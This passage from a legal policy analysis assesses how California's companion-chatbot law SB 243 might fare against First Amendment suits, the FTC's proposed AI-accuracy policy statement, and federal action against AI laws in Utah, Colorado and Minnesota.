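California can distinguish SB 243's warning from social media warning labels. The warning says only that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which resembles an age rating more than a claim about medical research. It also describes the operator's own product, whereas a social media label appears in front of other people's posts. These differences help California defend the warning, but it is still the most exposed of SB 243's notices.

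The annual report required by SB 243 raises a separate problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California rule that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court objected to making companies take public positions on contested subjects. SB 243 mostly requires a count of crisis referrals and a description of safety procedures. But it also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation without defining them, so an operator might complain that the state is forcing it to endorse a disputed measure, though this complaint is weaker than X's.

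### Limits on what a chatbot may say

The limit on sexual content for known minors has the best precedent of all the duties. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny, because a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them and the burden on adults was incidental. SB 243's ban on sexually explicit images covers similar material, though its definition is not identical. SB 243 also bars a chatbot from directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. This is close to solicitation, and the First Amendment does not protect the solicitation of crimes.

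*Paxton* is much weaker support for rules about self-harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let the state create a new category of speech that children may not receive. Opponents of the suicide protocol would cite *Brown* and add that the protocol covers adults.

Challengers could also cite a December 2025 injunction against Arkansas's Act 901, which bars social media platforms from using features they know can have harmful effects, including suicide. The judge found that the act probably restricts "a substantial amount of protected speech", according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). California's law differs because it requires an operator to keep a protocol and lets it decide most of the contents, whereas Arkansas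 judged platforms by their features' effects on users. Oregon's SB 1546 would be harder to defend on this point because, as Baker Botts described the bill in February 2026, it required a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when it detected suicidal ideation in a user of any age.

Adam's Law gives challengers another target in its session and daily limits. *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors* (Bissell, 2026) describes a February 2026 ruling in which a federal judge blocked a Virginia law limiting minors' access to social media. That law set a default limit of one hour a day for users under 16, which a parent could change. California's limits work in much the same way. They fit the child safety exemption better than the suicide protocol does, but they may be in more danger from a First Amendment suit.

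The social media rulings apply directly only if a chatbot's replies count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims over Sewell Setzer's death proceed and declined, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. She allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive information. Developers argue that limits on chatbots unconstitutionally restrict speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, relies on *Brown*, in which the Court gave interactive video games full First Amendment protection even though they were a new medium. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, says the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models but not others.

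The comparison with social media is weakest for chatbot replies. A state that restricts access to a social network cuts users off from other people, who have an undisputed right to speak, but no person writes or selects a chatbot's individual replies. If courts decide that those replies are not speech, the suicide protocol becomes much easier to defend, though users' own rights would still apply. If the replies are speech, the operator may have a stronger claim than a social network has, because the words come from its own product. The required notices raise a First Amendment issue either way, because they force a company to make a statement.

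### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The FTC had 90 days to issue the policy statement required by section 7 of the order (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), but it did not announce a proposed version until 1 July 2026. Its announcement cited the order and reported a 2–0 vote to seek comments (FTC, 2026). Sequeira (2026) covered the proposal for the news service Stateline in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, and no final version appears to have followed.

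The FTC's proposed policy statement assumes that users expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company may therefore deceive users if it steers the system toward an undisclosed objective they neither requested nor expect. The FTC says its statute could impliedly preempt a state law that requires such steering. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its model's objective to users, but a line "buried in terms of service" may not be enough. The FTC's main example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, not a child safety law.

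This theory is a poor fit for a rule that a chatbot must refuse or redirect. Suppose a user asks for the lethal dose of a drug. A suicide protocol may lead the chatbot to withhold the truthful answer and offer a hotline number. The state has changed the output, but the user can see that the chatbot did not answer and has no reason to believe anything false. SB 243 also requires the operator to publish details of its protocol. The FTC would have a better case against a law that made a chatbot quietly give the wrong dose, which SB 243 does not do.

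Under the FTC's proposal, blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no concern, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). The FTC therefore does not regard every refusal as deceptive, though this exception may not cover information about suicide, much of which is legal. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, described chatbots that advise children on suicide as a consumer protection issue that the agency "can't ignore", according to AdExchanger's *FTC Commissioner Mark Meador*. The notice that a chatbot is not human directly serves the FTC's purpose of preventing deception.

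Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC to drop the proposal. They argued in a joint comment that the FTC has no authority to declare state law preempted, and that the agency concedes its statute does not expressly preempt state law (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also wrote that safety measures, such as refusing to help make weapons of mass destruction, do not reduce a model's accuracy. This is too simple, since a refusal can withhold accurate information. Their claim that most consumers expect a product to comply with the law is more persuasive.

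Arnold & Porter notes that even without a direct conflict, the FTC could argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one by making hidden distortion more likely. This argument might work against a law that leads a company to make many small adjustments it cannot easily explain to users. It is weak against a requirement to refer users to crisis services.

### The seven duties compared

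The ratings below are estimates based on these authorities. The NetChoice suits described above concern social media, and none challenges a companion chatbot law.

| Duty in SB 243 | Child safety protection? | Most serious ground | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Doubtful | Compelled speech | Low |
| Suicide and self-harm protocol | Disputed | Limits on speech | Moderate |
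| Warning about suitability for minors | Probably | Compelled speech | Moderate |
| AI disclosure to known minors | Yes | Compelled speech | Low |
| Break reminder to known minors | Yes | Compelled speech | Low to moderate |
| Limit on sexual content for known minors | Yes | Limits on speech | Low |
| Annual report | Disputed | Compelled speech | Low to moderate |

### Where commentators draw the line

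Few of the groups involved distinguish between children and everyone else, as the exemption does. State attorneys general defend consumer protection as a whole. A bipartisan group of 36 warned Congress in November 2025 that preemption would have "disastrous consequences", according to Baker Botts, and the comment to the FTC says that states are filling a gap Congress has left. An exemption for children alone would leave much of the states' consumer protection work unprotected.

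Child safety groups have mostly complained that SB 243 does too little. ArcaMax reported that Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support over "industry-friendly exemptions". The industry group TechNet opposed the bill even with those exemptions. The stricter duties toward minors that child safety advocates want would stay within the exemption from the federal order, but would give companies more reason to sue under the First Amendment.

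Free speech groups care more about who controls AI output than about the user's age. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC would judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and argues that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state laws force companies to carry or censor speech, but it urges the agency to show restraint and prefers education to regulation.

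In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert argues that the harms alleged in Florida's suit against OpenAI indicate which problems with chatbots might deserve a statutory ban. A legislature that started from those harms could write narrower rules than a general duty to keep users safe, and narrow rules are easier to defend under strict scrutiny.

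## What the federal government has done about state laws so far

Since Trump signed the order, federal officials have openly opposed at least three state AI measures: a bill in Utah, an anti-discrimination act in Colorado and a ban on "nudification" tools in Minnesota. None of them regulates companion chatbots, but the Utah bill and the Minnesota ban were partly about protecting children.

### Utah's AI Transparency Act

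Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google executive, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, early in 2026. According to the business news site PYMNTS, the bill would have made companies that build the largest AI models publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who raised concerns. It would have capped penalties at $1 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says companies would also have had to explain how they were reducing cybersecurity threats. A legislative committee approved the bill unanimously.

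In a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo mentions neither the child-protection plans nor any legal defect. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the pressure public three days later. According to the newsletter Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, officials also spoke to Fiefia several times and told him that no change would make the bill acceptable.

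In a joint letter quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026), Republican state lawmakers objected that officials were pressing Utah and other states to abandon protections for constituents, "including young people". The Utah bill failed, but Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, reported in late February that other proposals in the same session, on chatbots and deepfakes, were still advancing.

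An earlier client note from Mintz (2026) contrasted the White House's opposition to HB 286 with the child safety exemption. The White House's memo opposing the bill did not breach the exemption, which restricts only what the White House may propose to Congress. But the memo counts against the broad reading as a prediction of how officials behave, because Sacks had said two months earlier that the administration was not pushing back on child safety rules. The most likely reason for the opposition is that HB 286 regulated the developers of advanced models. Five weeks after the memo, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all. If that was the reason, adding child-protection plans to a bill about developers did not help it survive, but a bill aimed at chatbots might have fared differently.

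### Colorado's AI Act

The Justice Department first intervened in a case against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, when it moved to join a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. The suit challenged Colorado's AI Act, the only state law Trump had singled out in the order. The act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, housing and loans. It would have required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

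xAI had sued on 9 April on several grounds, including the First Amendment and the dormant Commerce Clause. The department relied only on the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts discrimination by states. Barnes &amp; Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out its two claims. The first was that the act made companies liable when a system's results differed between groups, even if nobody intended it. To even out the statistics, the department argued, companies would have to take race and sex into account and so discriminate against somebody else. The second claim concerned an exemption for systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which the department said permitted intentional discrimination.

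Neither claim would work against SB 243. That law treats minors differently from adults, but courts are far more lenient about distinctions based on age than about those based on race or sex. The department joined the case under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the Attorney General join suits over the denial of equal protection, so it could not use that section to join a First Amendment suit against a chatbot law. The argument most easily reused against chatbot laws was the one about interstate commerce, which xAI made and the department did not.

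It is also uncertain whether the Task Force was behind the intervention. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) notes that the department's press statement did not mention the Task Force. The department did not immediately answer a reporter's question about the connection, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department's complaint did cite the policy in the order.

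Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on these claims. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the court decided a motion for a preliminary injunction. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that a magistrate judge issued an order blocking enforcement on 27 April. On 1 May, a week after the department's motion, legislators introduced a replacement, and Governor Jared Polis signed it later that month. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on disclosure. It drops the bias audits and the diversity provision that the department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

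*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from the federal government and industry. The lawsuit probably hastened it, but Polis had been asking legislators to revise the act for two years, and the new law drew on recommendations from a working group he convened in fall 2025. A state whose leaders support its chatbot law would have less reason than Colorado had to repeal or weaken it.

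### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law is the closest test of the child safety exemption so far, because it protects children and adults with the same rule. The House passed it 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

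The law bars whoever owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. To nudify is to create a realistic image of an intimate part that the original did not show, and intimate parts include the inner thigh and the breast. Liability falls on the company rather than the user, and it is strict, so the state need not prove that the company knew about the image or intended it. The civil penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*, and victims can also sue for damages. The law exempts tools that demand real "technical skill" from the user, as The Next Web (2026) noted.

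Fortune (2026) explains that state and federal deepfake laws typically punish the people who make the images, not the companies that supply the tools. Texas also made website and app owners liable, but only if they knew that the person shown had not consented or if they failed to remove the image promptly when told about it.

Legislators heard from three women who had known and trusted the man who nudified their pictures. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that she had trusted him for over 20 years and that he had done the same to more than 80 other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also described schoolboys who circulated fake nudes of their classmates. It included an estimate that users of one AI tool had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting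 children. According to Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, the tool was Grok and the estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that has clashed with Musk before.

By those numbers, fewer than 1 percent of the images showed children, but that is still more than 2,000 images a day. Supporters have presented the law chiefly as a protection for children. Its author in the House, Jess Hanson, called it "a law designed to protect children from sexual exploitation" in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). These facts could support either side of an argument over whether the ban counts as a child safety protection under the order.

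### xAI's First Amendment claim

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that Minnesota may act against nonconsensual sexual images but argues that the ban also covers lawful speech, because it has no exceptions for consent, art or parody. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," its lawyer told the court. He suggested that legislators could fix the law by focusing on consent and distribution, or by protecting platforms that act in good faith. xAI says its own rules already forbid such images and that it has sued users who got around its safeguards. It also objected to the penalties, calculating that 100,000 banned images could cost a company $50 billion.

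The state replied that banning users from making the images is not enough, because a victim first has to discover an image and trace whoever made it. It also asked the judge to dismiss the suit, partly on the grounds that the First Amendment interest belongs to Grok's users and xAI cannot assert other people's rights. If courts accept that argument, it could help states defend limits on chatbot replies, where a company might also have to rely on its users' rights. The judge in Florida's Setzer case, however, let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive information.

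Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* that the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, shared xAI's concern that some of the law's language was too broad. According to Klasfeld's earlier article, the ban differs from federal law in imposing strict liability and having no exception for matters of public concern, such as political satire.

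### The Justice Department's statement of interest

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, the day before the hearing on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Such a statement lets the department give a court its view without becoming a party to the case. The department said it shared Minnesota's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery but objected to how the state wrote its law. It took no position on whether the judge should grant the injunction. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* has the fullest account.

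Most of the reported argument compares the ban with federal statutes. One of them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. The department said federal law punishes only people who act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and covers images of adults only when the adult does not consent. Minnesota's ban has none of these limits. As an example, the department said the state law could cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, while federal law would not.

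A state may usually go further than Congress has, so these differences alone do not make the ban invalid. They matter more under the First Amendment, because a narrower federal rule suggests the state could have achieved its aim while restricting less speech.

The department also made a broader policy argument. It cited executive orders that call for one national standard instead of "50 discordant state ones" and warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security". That warning would apply to chatbot laws as easily as to nudification bans.

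Neither The Next Web nor Gizmodo reported that the filing mentioned the Task Force or the child safety exemption. But Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed the filing, and the Department of Justice memo that created the Task Force makes the associate attorney general its vice chair. His signature and the reference to the administration's AI orders suggest that the filing served the same policy as the Task Force, whether or not the Task Force prepared it.

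Klasfeld also raised the possibility that the administration was doing a favor for Musk, whom he calls Trump's biggest donor. xAI was the plaintiff in the Colorado case as well. But the department did not join every xAI case. The company sued in December 2025 over a California law on the disclosure of training data, and Axios reported that the department's entry into the Colorado case four months later was the first such intervention. Two filings are too few to show whether the department acted out of loyalty to Musk or opposition to state AI laws, and both may have played a part.

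The department only filed an opinion in someone else's lawsuit against the nudification ban, though it could have sued Minnesota itself. In another 2026 case, *United States v. Minnesota*, the federal government sued the state over its ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The department may have held back on the nudification ban because the administration had promised to leave child safety laws alone, which would make it awkward to sue over a law against sexual images of children.

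### The rulings

District Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in an *Order* of 31 July, refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification before it took effect. He wrote that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to request the block, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. On 4 September he also denied a preliminary injunction, finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

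Frank did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, from the case tracker AI Challenge Watch, notes that he did not discuss xAI's likelihood of success. His ruling was only a limited defeat for the Justice Department, because the department had not asked for an injunction and he did not reject its criticisms of the law.

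xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a group of Midwestern states that includes Minnesota, granted the company an injunction for the duration of its appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). News reports described the law itself as on hold, although xAI had originally asked Frank to bar enforcement only against xAI. The injunction appears to have remained in place since.

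Because the judges did not explain their order, it is a poor guide to the final result. They may have thought the ban probably violates the First Amendment, or they may have disagreed with Frank about xAI's delay and the harm xAI faced. There is also no way to tell whether the department's filing influenced them.

### What the Minnesota case means for chatbot laws

The case confirms that the child safety exemption does not keep the Justice Department out of court. The department filed in support of a company challenging a law that had almost unanimous support from both parties and that its sponsors defended as a protection for children. Read literally, the order allows this. The law firm Moore & Van Allen's assurance that such laws "will not be subject to a preemption challenge" now looks unreliable, even though the department apparently did not claim preemption.

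The specific objections fit California's chatbot laws less well. SB 243's limit on sexual content and Adam's Law's rules on chatbot behavior require companies to take reasonable measures, not to prevent every failure, and companies could owe far less per violation. AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, was closer to Minnesota's approach.

The department would also find it harder to compare a state chatbot law with federal law. Congress has passed a law on sexual deepfakes, so the department could point to narrower federal rules on the same conduct. Congress has not passed a comparable law on companion chatbots. If it does, a state law that goes further will face the same criticism, even if the federal law allows stricter state laws.

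Some of the department's complaints were about adults: the missing consent rule, the adult who alters a picture of himself, and the man in the swimming pool. A ban covering only images of children would have avoided these complaints, though not the one about strict liability. This suggests that the department would find it easier to attack duties that chatbot laws impose for all users, such as the suicide protocol, than duties owed only to minors.

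### The Commerce evaluation and federal money

The order required Commerce to publish an evaluation of state AI laws by 11 March 2026, which could have shown officially how the administration classifies child safety laws. In a report that month, S&P Global described the evaluation as a road map for the Task Force's lawsuits. Cooper and colleagues found that Commerce still had not released it on 29 April, and it appears not to have been published since. Without it, states cannot tell whether Commerce considers SB 243, or any other law that protects children, to be "onerous".

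The delay also holds up the broadband penalty and the FCC's proceeding, both of which depend on the evaluation. No state is known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. But the Utah memo, which did not mention money, suggests that political pressure can work without a formal list.

The Task Force can sue without waiting for the evaluation, but the Justice Department is not known to have filed anything against SB 243 or any other companion chatbot law. In both Colorado and Minnesota, the department entered a case that xAI had already started. A company's suit against a chatbot law would give the department the same opportunity.
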